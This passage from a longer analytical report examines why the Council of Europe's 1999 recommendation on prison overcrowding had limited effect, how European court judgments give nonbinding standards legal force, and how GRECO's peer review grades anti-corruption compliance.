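The last row counts prison systems, of which the United Kingdom has three, and no longer includes Russia, which held about a third of Europe's prisoners in 2021 (Aebi and Cocco 2026, *Prisons and Prisoners in Europe 2025*). Removing one country hardly affects a median, but removing Russia makes the totals impossible to compare. Totals were misleading even before Russia left. The number of prisoners in Europe fell by about 200,000 between 1999 and 2014, but mostly in eastern Europe, above all in Russia, so the total is a poor measure of the recommendation's success.

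The table suggests that Europe imprisons a smaller share of its people than it did in 2012, but that overcrowding is about as common as in 2014. Both can be true because the differences between prison systems have grown. The Council of Europe considers overcrowding imminent when more than 90 per cent of places are filled. In 2014 only 16 of 52 prison services were below that level, but by January 2025, 25 of 50 were. Only eight systems were within 5 per cent of the median, so the European average describes few of them.

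### What counts as a prison place

Each state decides how to count its prison places. A shared cell in Finland must have at least 5.5 square metres per prisoner, while Romania calculates capacity at 4 square metres and Lithuania allows 3.1 in its open and semi-open prisons. Finland had 110 inmates per 100 places in 2025. If they all lived in shared cells of the minimum size, each would still have 5 square metres, more than in a Romanian prison that was exactly full.

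A government can also raise its official capacity without building anything. Czech law requires 4 square metres per inmate in a shared cell but lets the prison service reduce this to 3 when overcrowding affects the whole country, so a 12-square-metre cell for three people could officially hold four. Denmark has raised its capacity by registering single cells as double ones. Austria gave Aebi and Cocco no total capacity figure, explaining that it could add bunk beds if necessary. At least 11 prison services reported that their figures did not match the survey's standard definition of capacity, including four of the nine on the Council's list (Türkiye, Croatia, Hungary and Belgium).

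EuroPris' *From Challenges to Solutions* (2025), based on a survey of 33 national and regional prison services, describes a related problem, "threshold drift". Prisons exceed their limits in an emergency, staff get used to it, and the old limits never fully return. Density figures will understate crowding wherever official capacity also rises.

The anti-torture committee avoids some of these problems by applying its own minimum of 4 square metres per person in shared cells, and it has found overcrowding in more countries than the survey has. In one prison it visited in 2025, four people shared a 6-square-metre cell for most of the day. Two had bunks and the others slept on mattresses half tucked under the bed. The committee found that crowding was worst in large city prisons and that the number of people held before trial had risen significantly. It warned that overcrowding risked becoming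 normal in a number of countries. Its visits can reveal crowding that a national average hides, although they are not a random sample. In Croatia, where prisons were at 123 per cent of capacity nationally, some reached 190 per cent.

### More probation without less prison

States did follow one part of the recommendation by expanding community sanctions. According to the Council of Europe's *Alternative sanctions to imprisonment grow moderately in Europe*, 28 of the 36 jurisdictions with comparable data had more people on probation than in prison in January 2025. The number of people on probation had grown by 2.7 per cent in a year.

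But community sanctions can grow without replacing prison. A court that starts to order unpaid work may use it for burglars who would otherwise have gone to prison, or for shoplifters who would otherwise have paid a fine. The second use is the net-widening that the draft commentary on electronic tagging warned of, and it leaves prisons as full as before.

Marcelo Aebi, Natalia Delgrande and Yann Marguet of the University of Lausanne looked for this effect in a 2015 article, using SPACE data to compare the numbers of people in prison and on probation in 29 European countries between 1990 and 2010. *Have Community sanctions and measures widened the net*, a summary by the probation confederation CEP, reports that both numbers rose in almost every country and that trends in crime did not account for the increase. In 2010, England and Wales, Poland and Latvia were among the countries with many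 people both in prison and on probation, while Finland, Norway and Switzerland had few of either.

Aebi, Delgrande and Marguet then added each country's probationers to its prisoners. If community sanctions only replaced prison, that sum would be the number of prisoners the country would have had without those sanctions. In some countries the sum was so high that the researchers rejected this assumption and concluded that net-widening had taken place.

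The calculation is good evidence that community sanctions did not replace prison one for one. It cannot show how many people on probation would otherwise have gone to prison, and prison numbers might have risen even faster without the new sanctions. The probation figures also measure alternatives to prison imperfectly, since SPACE II includes people on conditional release, who have already served part of a prison sentence. About half of the period came before the 1999 recommendation, so the study tests community sanctions in general, not the added effect of the recommendation.

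The latest surveys also suggest that probation is not simply replacing prison. Eight systems appear on both of the Council's lists of significant changes in imprisonment and probation rates between January 2024 and January 2025. Both rates rose in Türkiye, Sweden, Croatia, Armenia and Catalonia, and both fell in Georgia and Estonia. Only Montenegro had a higher imprisonment rate and a lower probation rate. One year is too short to prove anything, but a simple replacement would have moved the rates in opposite directions. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Community sentences won’t solve Europe’s prison problem* reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion about eight countries between 2000 and 2014.

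Prisons can also stay full when community sanctions do replace prison, because the number of prisoners depends on how many people enter and how long they stay. Suppose a country's courts send 10,000 people to prison each year, 6,000 for two months and 4,000 for a year. On an average day, the prisons hold 1,000 people serving short sentences and 4,000 serving long ones. If the courts replace half of the short sentences with unpaid work, admissions fall by 30 per cent, but the number of prisoners falls by only 500, or 10 per cent. If the longer sentences also grow by a month and a half, the prisons are as full as before.

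A state could follow the advice on community sanctions and cancel out the benefit by ignoring the advice on sentence length. Something like this seems to have happened in parts of Europe. The Council of Europe attributed the small decline in prisoners in the years before 2016 mainly to a decrease in short sentences, but the number of people serving ten years or more rose by 2.1 per cent between 2013 and 2014. Aebi and Cocco also find that countries with high imprisonment rates often have long average stays.

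### Why this recommendation has done worse than others

Most of the successes in the Council's penal record only required a prison service or police force to change its own conduct. Danish officials rewrote their prison regulations, and officers in a Norwegian prison apparently changed how they searched people. Prison services have far less influence over overcrowding. Most of those that replied to EuroPris had a limited or advisory role in release decisions, and only around half thought they had enough power to deal with a sudden rise in numbers. The Netherlands can postpone admissions when its prisons are full, but the Council of Europe has warned that a sentence loses much of its purpose if people wait months or years to serve it.

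Prison officials who want fewer prisoners therefore have to persuade other people. At their 2012 conference in Rome, European prison directors met judges and prosecutors to explain how sentencing and pre-trial detention affected their prisons. Belgium's prison service has lobbied judges and members of parliament, but the country remains on the list of severely overcrowded systems. The 1999 recommendation covers judges and prosecutors, but the ministers address their recommendations to governments, and a government cannot tell an independent judge what sentence to pass.

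Parliaments can change the law, but they have often made it harsher. The Council of Europe observed in the white paper that, since 1999, states had responded to terrorism and organised crime with longer sentences, and that public opinion on crime seemed to have hardened in many of them. Some binding international agreements also required states to make certain serious offences punishable by prison, whereas the recommendation to use prison less was not binding. Even in the Netherlands, which has one of the lowest imprisonment rates in Europe, more than forty proposals to expand community sanctions and limit pre-trial detention failed for lack of political support.

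European states spent €27 billion on prisons in 2013, and the anti-torture committee argues that supervising people in the community is cheaper and more effective. Following the recommendation should therefore save money, but a government has to pay for probation officers before it can close any prison wings, and it may never close them if the courts keep filling the cells. According to EuroPris, England and Wales still spend little on alternatives compared with new prisons. Sweden built more places without a matching increase in staff and activities, and its prisons soon came under pressure again.

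The wording is also vague. According to the white paper, most people accepted the principle of prison as a last resort but interpreted it differently. A judge who passes a short prison sentence for repeated theft may sincerely believe that nothing else would work. An inspector can check whether a prisoner in isolation gets two hours of human contact a day, but has no comparable way to check whether a sentence was a last resort.

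In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, a range of governments used early and temporary release to prevent outbreaks, and their prison populations fell significantly. The CPT noted that several states had acted on chronic overcrowding only in a crisis, despite its long-standing recommendations. Prison numbers have risen steadily since the pandemic. This suggests that many states already had the legal means to hold fewer people but lacked the will to keep using them. However, emergency releases do not change how many people the courts convict or how long their sentences are, so some of the fall would have been hard to sustain.

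### How Lithuania halved its prison population

Lithuania had nearly 10,000 prisoners in 2012 and about 4,500 in 2024. According to EuroPris, the prison service says the number fell because parliament reformed the Criminal Code several times and expanded the alternatives to prison. Both changes match what the ministers recommended in 1999. Emigration cannot explain a fall of more than half, because the country has lost a much smaller share of its inhabitants.

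The recommendation may have given Lithuanian reformers ideas or arguments, but it cannot explain why Lithuania did better than its neighbour Latvia, which received the same text. The three Baltic states differed in how far their lawmakers and courts acted on the advice. Latvia has included alternatives to prison in its national strategies but makes limited use of them, and its prison population has risen markedly in the past five years. In January 2025 it had 189 prisoners per 100,000 inhabitants, against 154 in Lithuania. Estonia has reduced imprisonment over two decades through reforms, diversion from prosecution and community sanctions.

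Even when prison numbers fall, policy is not always the cause. The Dutch prison population dropped by 22 per cent in the years after mid-2006, but Allen, in a paper for a UN crime prevention institute, cautioned that changes in counting might explain part of the drop. The criminologist Hans-Jörg Albrecht observed that rapid declines often surprise criminal justice officials. A decline that officials did not expect is hard to credit to a recommendation they were carrying out.

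Lithuania's spare prison places have made other standards easier to meet. Its prisons held fewer than 71 people per 100 places in January 2025, and the prison service told Aebi and Cocco that it was trying to give each person in a shared cell the recommended 4 square metres, up from 3.1 or 3.6. But the prisons had other problems. When the anti-torture committee visited in February 2024, its main concerns were widespread violence between prisoners, abundant illegal drugs and the lack of help for people who used them (CPT, 2025).

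## What courts and binding law add

Governments could ignore the 1999 advice on overcrowding without breaking the law, but they have a legal duty to act if the European Court of Human Rights finds that a cell is crowded enough to violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers for detainees therefore try to use nonbinding standards in arguments about the Convention.

Soft law hardens, or gains legal force, when the European Court of Human Rights adopts its standards in a judgment. The process usually starts with a broadly worded right in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 or the right to a fair trial in Article 6. Neither article sets out what a police station or prison must do, so the judges look for evidence in recommendations and inspection reports. Any requirement they adopt becomes part of their interpretation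 of the treaty. The judgment binds only the state that lost, but people in other countries can bring the same complaint and expect to win, which gives their courts and parliaments a reason to change the rules first.

The recommendation itself remains nonbinding throughout. Only the court's version of it has legal force, and that version can differ from the original.

### A lawyer in the police station

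In May 2001, police in İzmir arrested Yusuf Salduz, who was 17, on suspicion of joining an illegal demonstration in support of the PKK, a Kurdish militant organisation. Officers questioned him at about one in the morning without a lawyer, and he confessed. He later withdrew the confession and alleged that the police had beaten him, but a State Security Court used it as the main evidence to convict him.

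Turkish law entitled ordinary suspects to a lawyer from the start of police custody and made one obligatory for minors, but a 1992 law removed these rights from anyone accused of an offence tried by the State Security Courts. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Salduz v. Turkey* (2008) quotes the anti-torture committee's requests that Turkey end this exception, made after a visit in 1997 and again after visits in 2000 and 2001. Between 1997 and 2001, Turkey cut the period without a lawyer from four days to two for people suspected of collective offences. It lifted the restriction in 2003, and a new code in 2005 gave everyone in custody access to a lawyer.

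In 2007 a chamber of the Strasbourg court found, by five votes to two, that the absence of a lawyer during police questioning had not made Salduz's trial unfair, because he had a lawyer in court and his confession was not the only evidence. The Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, disagreed and ruled that suspects should have access to a lawyer from their first police interrogation unless there are compelling reasons, in the particular case, to restrict it. It also held that convicting someone on the basis of incriminating statements made without a lawyer does, in principle, irreparable damage to the defence.

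The judges observed that their principles were in line with generally recognised international standards, and quoted the 1973 and 2006 prison rules, the committee's reports and several UN texts. They also noted that the committee had repeatedly called access to a lawyer a fundamental safeguard against ill-treatment. A concurring opinion, available on Lexploria, goes further, describing the standards as the framework for the court's case law.

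The standards did not fit the case exactly. The 1973 rule gave prisoners awaiting trial a lawyer but did not mention police interviews. The committee wanted lawyers in police stations mainly to deter beatings, whereas the court was protecting the fairness of the trial. The committee had also asked for another independent lawyer to come if the police had good reason to delay a suspect's own, but the court's rule did not include this. The court did, however, attach a consequence that the committee had no power to impose, since prosecutors who rely on a confession made without a lawyer now risk losing the conviction.

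The judgment cannot have caused Turkey's new laws, which came three and five years earlier. The committee's repeated requests and Turkey's campaign at the time to join the EU are likelier influences. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2012), a legal advocacy group, nevertheless thought that Turkey needed to do more to comply with the judgment. Its *Submission to the Committee of Ministers*, the body that supervises how states carry out judgments, called the changes of 2003 and 2005 largely cosmetic and asked for closer supervision. According to the Council of Europe's *Salduz v. Turkey*, further changes in 2016 let a court delay a suspect's access to a lawyer for 24 hours for certain offences, but the police may not question the suspect during that time.

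### French law and the EU directive

The judgment had a clearer effect on countries that had not been parties to the case. In October 2009, in *Dayanan v Turkey*, the court extended the rule to a suspect who had said nothing in his interview. It held that suspects should have a lawyer's help from the moment they enter custody, even if there is no confession to exclude.

French law did not meet this standard. Suspects could talk to a lawyer for half an hour at the start of police custody, but the lawyer could not attend the questioning. In July 2010 the French Constitutional Council struck down the ordinary custody rules and gave parliament a year to replace them. It relied on the French constitution and on the large increase in the use of police custody. Three months later the Strasbourg court ruled against France in *Brusco*. A French law of 14 April 2011 allowed lawyers to attend questioning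 from 1 June, but on 15 April the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, declined to wait until then. It held that states must respect the Strasbourg court's decisions even before they face a case there or change their own law.

The Court of Cassation cited Strasbourg's rulings as its reason, so they clearly influenced French practice for those six weeks. Their contribution to the new law is harder to estimate, because the Constitutional Council had already required parliament to act.

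The EU then put the rule into legislation. Under Directive 2013/48, suspects are entitled to a lawyer before the police question them, and the lawyer may take part in the interview. Member states, except for Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom, had until November 2016 to comply. They may suspend these rights temporarily before trial, but only for "compelling reasons", the phrase used in *Salduz*. The directive limits these reasons to preventing serious harm to someone and preventing substantial damage to the criminal case. The shared wording is good evidence that the directive's drafters worked from the judgment. The anti-torture committee's influence on the directive was indirect, through the judgment. The committee has since cited *Salduz* in its own standard on access to a lawyer, so its advice to governments is now also backed by a court ruling.

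### Four square metres or three

The anti-torture committee's minimum of 4 square metres per person in a shared cell, excluding the toilet, dates from the 1990s. In *Muršić v. Croatia*, a former inmate of Bjelovar Prison asked the Strasbourg court to adopt the same figure. He had been given less than 3 square metres for 50 days in total, 27 of them in a row, and between 3 and 4 square metres at other times. Croatian law already guaranteed 4 square metres, so he was complaining about a breach of a binding national rule as well as a European recommendation.

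In October 2016 the Grand Chamber kept the threshold of 3 square metres that the court had used in most earlier cases. According to the judgment on BAILII, the majority thought that the committee aims for more than the bare minimum of protection because it tries to prevent ill-treatment, whereas the court decides whether one person's treatment was inhuman or degrading and has to consider everything about their detention. National standards were no better guide, since they ranged from 4 square metres in Albania to 12 in Switzerland. The court followed the committee in leaving the toilet out of the calculation, but it counts the floor under the furniture.

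The official commentary on the prison rules, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2006)2-rev of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), summarises the resulting test. Below 3 square metres, there is a strong presumption of a violation. The government can normally rebut it only by showing that the shortfalls were brief, occasional and minor, that the prisoner had enough freedom of movement and activities outside the cell, and that the prison was generally adequate. Between 3 and 4 square metres, the court finds a violation only if other conditions, such as ventilation or access to exercise, are also bad. Above 4 square metres, space is no longer an issue, but the other conditions can still violate Article 3.

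For example, three people in a cell of 12 square metres have 4 square metres each, which satisfies the committee. If the prison adds a fourth person, each has 3 square metres. The committee will recommend removing one person, but the court will find no violation if the cell is clean and airy and the prisoners can exercise outside. If the prison adds a fifth, each has 2.4 square metres and the government must justify the lack of space.

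According to CGLJ's *ECtHR*, a news report on the judgment, the court found a violation for the 27 consecutive days when the applicant had 2.62 square metres, but not for the other periods when he had less than 3 square metres.

A court threshold can weaken a higher standard. A prison service that only wants to avoid losing in Strasbourg now has a reason to aim for 3 square metres. The Czech provision that allows 3 square metres when prisons are crowded matches that threshold, although this does not show that the judgment inspired it. To discourage this approach, the commentary advises states to implement the committee's figures anyway.

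### The dissent on hardened soft law

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque thought that the court was already bound to use 4 square metres. Pinto de Albuquerque (2016), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pinto de Albuquerque*, argues that there is a continuum between law and non-law, and that a nonbinding text moves along it as it acquires "hardening factors". He lists seven:

1. prescriptive language, such as "rules" or "standards"
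2. precise content
3. preparatory work or a commentary that explains the choices made
4. a thorough procedure and wide support among those who adopted the text
5. wide publicity
6. an independent body to interpret the text, or some form of follow-up
7. later practice that confirms it

In his view, a text with one or more of these factors can have the same legal effects as a treaty. A state that breaches it acts unlawfully, a state that follows it can rely on it in court, and it overrides conflicting law. It also cannot become soft law again. He argued that soft law can enrich binding human rights law but never weaken it. He considered the European Prison Rules the prototype of hardened soft law, and noted that the commentary on the 2006 version repeated the committee's standard of 4 square metres. He also accused the majority of downgrading the committee, because earlier judgments had attached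 "considerable importance" or "great weight" to such standards, whereas the court now merely "remains attentive" to them.

He is right that the court's language had cooled, and it is odd for judges to overrule the specialists on cell size without citing expert evidence. But his case for 4 square metres has weak points. The figure appears only in the commentary, which has a lower standing than the Rules, and the passage he quotes also includes a warning that the minima "should not be regarded as the norm". The committee itself had said in 2015 that it never considered its cell sizes absolute and that it was ultimately for the courts to decide whether someone's treatment was inhuman or degrading. He also describes the ministers' support as unanimous, although Denmark had made a reservation to the 2006 Rules on another point.

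His theory would also change how governments negotiate. Almost every penal recommendation has a commentary and some publicity, so nearly all of them could become binding under a test that one factor can satisfy. Governments would then have even more reason to refuse precise wording than they had over solitary confinement in 2020.

Three other judges reached the same figure through more cautious reasoning. In a joint dissent, also on Lexploria, they agreed with the majority that the committee's recommendations were relevant but not decisive. They still thought the court should have adopted the committee's standard because no one else had comparable experience of prisons throughout Europe. Their argument requires only that judges defer to expertise they lack, not that soft law become binding.

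### Italy's one-year deadline

When thousands of cases have the same cause, the court can issue a pilot judgment that tells the state to fix the underlying problem. By 2016 it had issued pilot judgments on prison overcrowding against Bulgaria, Hungary, Italy, Poland and Russia.

*Torreggiani and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2013, concerned seven prisoners who had each shared a cell of 9 square metres with two other men. The court gave Italy one year from May 2013, when the judgment became final, to create a remedy for people held in overcrowded prisons. Parliament expanded early release, temporarily raising the credit for good behaviour from 45 to 75 days for every six months served. In June 2014 the government introduced compensation for conditions that violated Article 3. Prisoners could get one day off their sentence for every ten days spent in those conditions, and people who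 had already left prison could claim €8 for each day.

Italy's prison population fell from almost 66,000 at the end of 2012 to about 52,000 at the end of 2015, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in March 2016. By the end of 2019 the number was above 60,000 again, and in 2025 Italy's prisons were among the most overcrowded in Europe.

The judgment achieved in about a year what the 1999 recommendation had not achieved in more than 13, but it was not the only cause of the drop in prisoners. In February 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court also reduced their number by striking down a law that had raised the penalties for cannabis offences. The deadline applied to the remedy, and the compensation scheme has lasted. The extra release credits expired at the end of 2015, and the prisons began to fill up again. As in Greece, a binding judgment helped bring about reform but did not commit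 later governments to a smaller prison population.

### Do courts only follow changes already under way?

The objection that standards only record what states already do also applies to the court. A sceptic could say that its judges rarely ask for more than most states already do.

The court's methods partly support this objection. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the court condemned the birching of offenders on the Isle of Man partly because the great majority of member states did not use judicial corporal punishment. Pinto de Albuquerque treats such "European consensus" as a pillar of the whole system. Turkey had reformed its law before *Salduz*, and the judges in *Muršić* declined to require more space per prisoner than their earlier cases had.

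But the court does not always wait for a majority. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), on the rights of children born outside marriage, it relied in part on two treaties that few states had ratified and Belgium had not. Even a court that follows the majority can change what the minority does. The ruling on access to a lawyer may have changed nothing in most states, but it made the French police let lawyers into interviews sooner than parliament had planned. The objection therefore implies that a judgment is likely to matter in fewer countries. In those that lag behind, the judgment may also bring forward a change that would have come later anyway.

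### Does it matter whether a decision is binding?

The cases above combine a ruling on an individual complaint, public attention, supervision by other governments and legal force. Comparing bodies that do similar work with and without legal force helps show how much depends on it.

Two UN committees, the Human Rights Committee and the Committee against Torture, decide individual complaints much as the Strasbourg court does, but their decisions do not bind states. Von Staden's *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness* compares how European states responded to the three bodies' findings on torture and ill-treatment up to the end of 2019. He included only states that had lost at least one such case before a UN committee. He counted a state as having complied with a court judgment if the Committee of Ministers had closed the case by the end of 2021. He assessed compliance with the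 UN committees' decisions using the committees' own follow-up reports.

He also separated past violations from threatened ones, which typically arose when a state planned to deport someone to a country where they risked torture.

| Type of finding | Complied with the Strasbourg court | Complied with the UN committees |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened violation | 10 of 14 (71%) | 64 of 88 (73%) |
| Past or continuing violation | 544 of 1,493 (36%) | 12 of 79 (15%) |
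| Past or continuing violation, without Russia | 57% | 27% |
| All, including 14 settlements before the court | 568 of 1,521 (37%) | 76 of 167 (46%) |

For past violations, states complied with the court's judgments at more than twice the rate they did with the UN committees' decisions. Remedying such violations may require a state to prosecute its police or rebuild its prisons. The committees' overall compliance rate is higher only because more than half of their decisions concerned threatened violations, compared with about 1 per cent of the court's. States comply readily with decisions on threatened violations, since cancelling a deportation requires little of them.

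Missing information might explain part of this gap, because 15 of the committees' 79 decisions on past violations do not appear in their follow-up reports and von Staden could not count them as resolved. Even if states had complied with all 15, the committees' rate would rise only to 34 per cent, still slightly below the court's. The comparison of threatened violations is less reliable because it uses only 14 judgments.

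Von Staden attributes the gap only partly to legal force. Other governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, whereas the UN committees monitor compliance with their own decisions, and the court is much better known. Compliance also varied by country. Azerbaijan, Russia and Hungary had low compliance with the court and no recorded compliance with the committees, so a binding judgment was not enough where a government was unwilling. Sweden, by contrast, has given nonbinding decisions legal effect through its own legislation. If an international complaints body finds that an expulsion would breach Sweden's treaty commitments, the Aliens Act requires the authorities to grant a residence permit unless there are exceptional reasons not to.

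Activists use international standards professionally, so their opinions suggest where legal force is most useful. In *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 243 professionals from nongovernmental organisations, 132 in human rights and 111 in environmental policy. Respondents pictured a fast-growing new democracy, imagined that a particular agreement did not exist, and rated how much influence their organisations would lose or gain, on a scale from −50 to +50. Each did this for one binding and one nonbinding agreement, in random order. The human rights group considered the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the environmental group considered the UN climate convention and the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of principles.

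The human rights activists thought losing the nonbinding declaration would hurt them about as much as losing the treaty, except in litigation, where they considered the treaty more useful. The environmental activists expected to lose about 10 points without the Rio Declaration and nearly 19 without the climate convention. Both groups thought international law helped them most in taking governments to court and holding them to their promises, and did little to build a country's capacity to act.

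These are opinions about influence rather than measurements of it, and the pairs of agreements differ in more than legal form. The Universal Declaration is world-famous, and later treaties turned many of its principles into binding law. Activists may value it so highly partly because of those treaties. The finding on litigation is easier to accept, since the Scottish prisoner who sued over slopping out also needed a binding right to bring his claim.

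On Guzman and Meyer's theory, comparing treaties with recommendations can mislead because states choose which commitments to make binding. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, describe studies comparing binding and nonbinding obligations as equivocal, but argue that precise obligations and effective procedures for dealing with noncompliance are essential. They note that states have tended to choose binding treaties when they strongly wanted to change behaviour, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

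Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, studied the opposite extreme, goals with no legal obligation or enforcement procedure. They searched 696 international environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but nonbinding. They excluded agreements that also contained binding targets to the same end, and those on small local problems, which left eight policy areas. For each area, they asked whether states had made costly changes after adopting the goal, and traced the history to see whether the goal could have been the reason.

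In five areas, including fisheries, desertification and the climate regime before the Paris Agreement, Benveniste and her colleagues found no costly policy change of the kind the goal called for. In a sixth, oil discharges from ships, policy did change, but technical advances and the threat of unilateral American rules explained the change better than the goal did. The remaining two cases were acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer. Most western European countries had already committed themselves to large cuts in sulphur emissions before the acid rain convention took effect in 1983. Britain changed its position later. The goal may have helped campaigners there, but so did the rise of the Green Party and the arrival of North Sea gas. On the ozone layer, states adopted a general goal in 1985 and binding limits on production and consumption two years later. They think the goal may have strengthened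 campaigns and encouraged countries that were already willing to act.

The study looked for any possible influence, so two areas out of eight is an upper limit. But a distant goal such as protecting the ozone layer differs from a rule that a prisoner should have an hour's exercise every day, which a prison can follow immediately and an inspector can check. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on ambitious goals alone, but weaker evidence against detailed standards that someone monitors.

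## Peer review and the counting of compliance

A detailed standard does not need a court to enforce it if governments are willing to check one another's compliance. Council of Europe inspectors visit prisons, but no group of governments grades each state on each penal recommendation. The Council has had a peer review body for corruption since 1999, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO).

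Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution (99) 5 establishing the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO)*, GRECO monitors how its members observe both a set of principles that the Committee of Ministers adopted in 1997 and later legal instruments against corruption. Its 48 members are the 46 Council of Europe states, Kazakhstan and the United States. It gives a verdict, with reasons, on compliance with every recommendation it makes, so outsiders can count the results themselves.

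### How a review works

GRECO chooses a theme for each round and evaluates its members on it. The fourth round covered members of parliament, judges and prosecutors. The fifth covers the police and, in central government, ministers, their advisers and the most senior officials. The sixth, on local and regional government, began in 2025.

The rules of procedure that the Council of Europe publishes for GRECO set out the steps of a review. The government answers a questionnaire at least three months before a team of experts from other member states arrives for a visit of up to five days. The experts draft a report with numbered recommendations, the government comments on it, and all the members discuss and adopt the report, usually within six months of the visit.

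Eighteen months later, the government reports what it has done. Two other members appoint rapporteurs, who propose a grade for each recommendation, depending on whether it has been implemented satisfactorily "or otherwise been dealt with in a satisfactory manner", partly implemented, or not implemented. The full membership adopts the grades, and after another 18 months GRECO repeats the process for the outstanding recommendations. If at least two-thirds of all the recommendations then have the top grade, GRECO normally ends the procedure.

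GRECO has a special procedure for states that lag behind. The head of the national delegation must report again within 12 months. GRECO's president can send a letter, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe can write to the foreign minister, and GRECO can ask the state to receive a high-level mission. As a last step, GRECO can publish a declaration of non-compliance, which, like the anti-torture committee's public statements, carries no penalty beyond the publicity. Emerging Europe's *GRECO declares Belarus non-compliant with anti-corruption standards* describes the first such declaration. Belarus had left 20 of its 24 recommendations outstanding since 2012 and had never let GRECO publish a report on it. Belarus is no longer a member of GRECO.

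Reports stay confidential until the state agrees to publication, but GRECO (2026) announced in its July newsletter that it now publishes a summary of the main findings if the full text has not appeared six months after adoption. It had published seven summaries by then, on Azerbaijan, Czechia, Hungary and Türkiye.

Governments could answer the questionnaire on the European Prison Rules however they liked, but GRECO is harder to satisfy. In GRECO's *Compliance Report Romania* (2025), Romanian authorities reported that the president's office had set up integrity training and held briefings. GRECO withheld full credit because it had seen no evidence that the most senior people had attended. The rapporteurs for that report came from Greece and Slovakia, and Slovakia had left most of its own fifth-round recommendations unimplemented. That gave its rapporteur a motive to be lenient, but Romania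 received the top grade for only two of 26 recommendations.

### The totals at the end of 2025

According to the Council of Europe's *Government leaders must lead by example in combating corruption and promoting integrity*, states had fully or partly implemented almost 90 per cent of the fourth-round recommendations by the end of 2025. In the fifth round, they had fully or partly implemented 69.6 per cent of the recommendations on central government, up from 63 per cent a year earlier, and 77.2 per cent of those on the police, up from 71.7 per cent.

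Full implementation is much rarer. Politis' *GRECO's 2025 Report Cites Cyprus Reforms as Examples of Good Practice*, a Cypriot news report on the same annual review, puts it at 22 per cent for central government and 35 per cent for the police, and says GRECO still considered the fifth-round results "globally unsatisfactory". Its figures for recommendations that states had not acted on are a few points higher than the Council's totals imply, so the two sets may not cover exactly the same reports. Even so, most of the 69.6 per cent must be partial implementation.

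The rise over the year is also hard to interpret. The total covers the 32 states for which GRECO had published reports on fifth-round progress, so it can change when a new state is added as well as when a state already counted improves. States that withhold their reports are presumably missing, and governments with poor results have the most reason to withhold them. Only summaries of the latest fifth-round findings on Azerbaijan, Czechia and Hungary are public.

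### Romania and the United Kingdom

How well a state appears to comply depends heavily on how one counts the middle grade. The table uses the latest fifth-round verdicts on four countries. The Italian figures come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Group of States against Corruption (GRECO)*, and the Danish figures come from Wahl's *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports* (2026).

| Country | Recommendations | Fully | Partly | Not | Share fully or partly | Share fully |
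|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 26 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 92% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 92% | 67% |
| Italy | 19 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 74% | 5% |
| Denmark | 14 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 21% | 14% |

Romania and the United Kingdom tie on the measure in the Council of Europe's press release, but the United Kingdom's full-implementation rate is more than eight times Romania's. Romania is far ahead of Denmark if partial implementation counts and behind if it does not. Counting partial implementation as half would put Romania at 50 per cent and the United Kingdom at 79, but that weight is arbitrary.

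The United Kingdom also had much more time than Romania. More than seven years passed between GRECO's evaluation of the United Kingdom in December 2017 and its latest verdict in March 2025, compared with two years for Romania, from June 2023 to June 2025.

Romania's fourth-round record suggests how much those extra five years may matter. According to the Council of Europe, in December 2017, two years after its evaluation, Romania had fully implemented two of 13 recommendations (15 per cent) and partly implemented four. About eight years later, the Council of Europe reported that Romania had fully implemented eight (62 per cent) and partly implemented two. Romania's 8 per cent in the fifth round may therefore reflect how soon it was measured rather than a refusal to comply.

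The combined measure can also hide progress. According to the British Ministry of Justice, the United Kingdom had fully implemented seven recommendations and partly implemented four by June 2023. By 2025 it had fully implemented one more, on handling police misconduct, after the National Crime Agency rewrote its disciplinary policy and opened an anonymous reporting channel. Its share of recommendations fully or partly implemented was 92 per cent on both dates.

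### Laws without application

Most of Romania's partial grades reflect work that had started but had not yet constrained anyone. GRECO had recommended integrity checks on ministers and their advisers before or on appointment. In April 2025, less than two months before GRECO's verdict, Romania enacted a law that allows, but does not require, a prime minister to ask candidates about their personal interests. The government had not yet adopted the rules for verifying the answers. GRECO graded the recommendation as partly implemented and called for the law to be applied swiftly.

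"Partly implemented" seems a fair description of a new law. But in the combined total of grades, the law counts for as much as a working system of checks would, and so does a study. GRECO had asked Romania to analyse its integrity legislation and then revise it. It graded the recommendation as partly implemented when the analysis was finished and a working group was discussing amendments.

The score also depends on how GRECO divides its recommendations. The first part of one recommendation asked Romania to analyse the corruption risks facing its most senior officials and include them in its integrity plans, and the second asked it to publish the plans. Romania had published the plans, but GRECO found that it had not complied "even partially" with the first part. The recommendation as a whole was rated partly implemented, so it adds a full point to the combined total. If GRECO had written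 two separate recommendations, the same conduct would have counted as one success and one failure, and Romania would have scored 50 per cent on this subject on either measure, instead of 100 per cent on the combined measure and zero on the other.

GRECO sometimes looks at what officials do with a new rule. It noted in its *Addendum to the Second Compliance Report United Kingdom* (2025) that National Crime Agency staff had sent 140 reports through the anonymous channel in a little over a year. In Romania, it recorded that the ethics adviser at the president's office had received no requests for counselling in 2024. The UK figure suggests that people use the new system, but the Romanian one could mean that nobody had a problem, that nobody trusted the adviser or that few people knew about the post.

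### Easy and hard recommendations

Every recommendation counts equally in the totals, whether it asks for a training course or for limits on a minister's next job. Some require a government only to consider a change. GRECO counted all the British police recommendations as implemented, including one on whether to restrict the jobs that officers may take after leaving the force. The government had considered extending the existing restrictions to all officers and decided against it, and GRECO accepted that it had given the matter due consideration.

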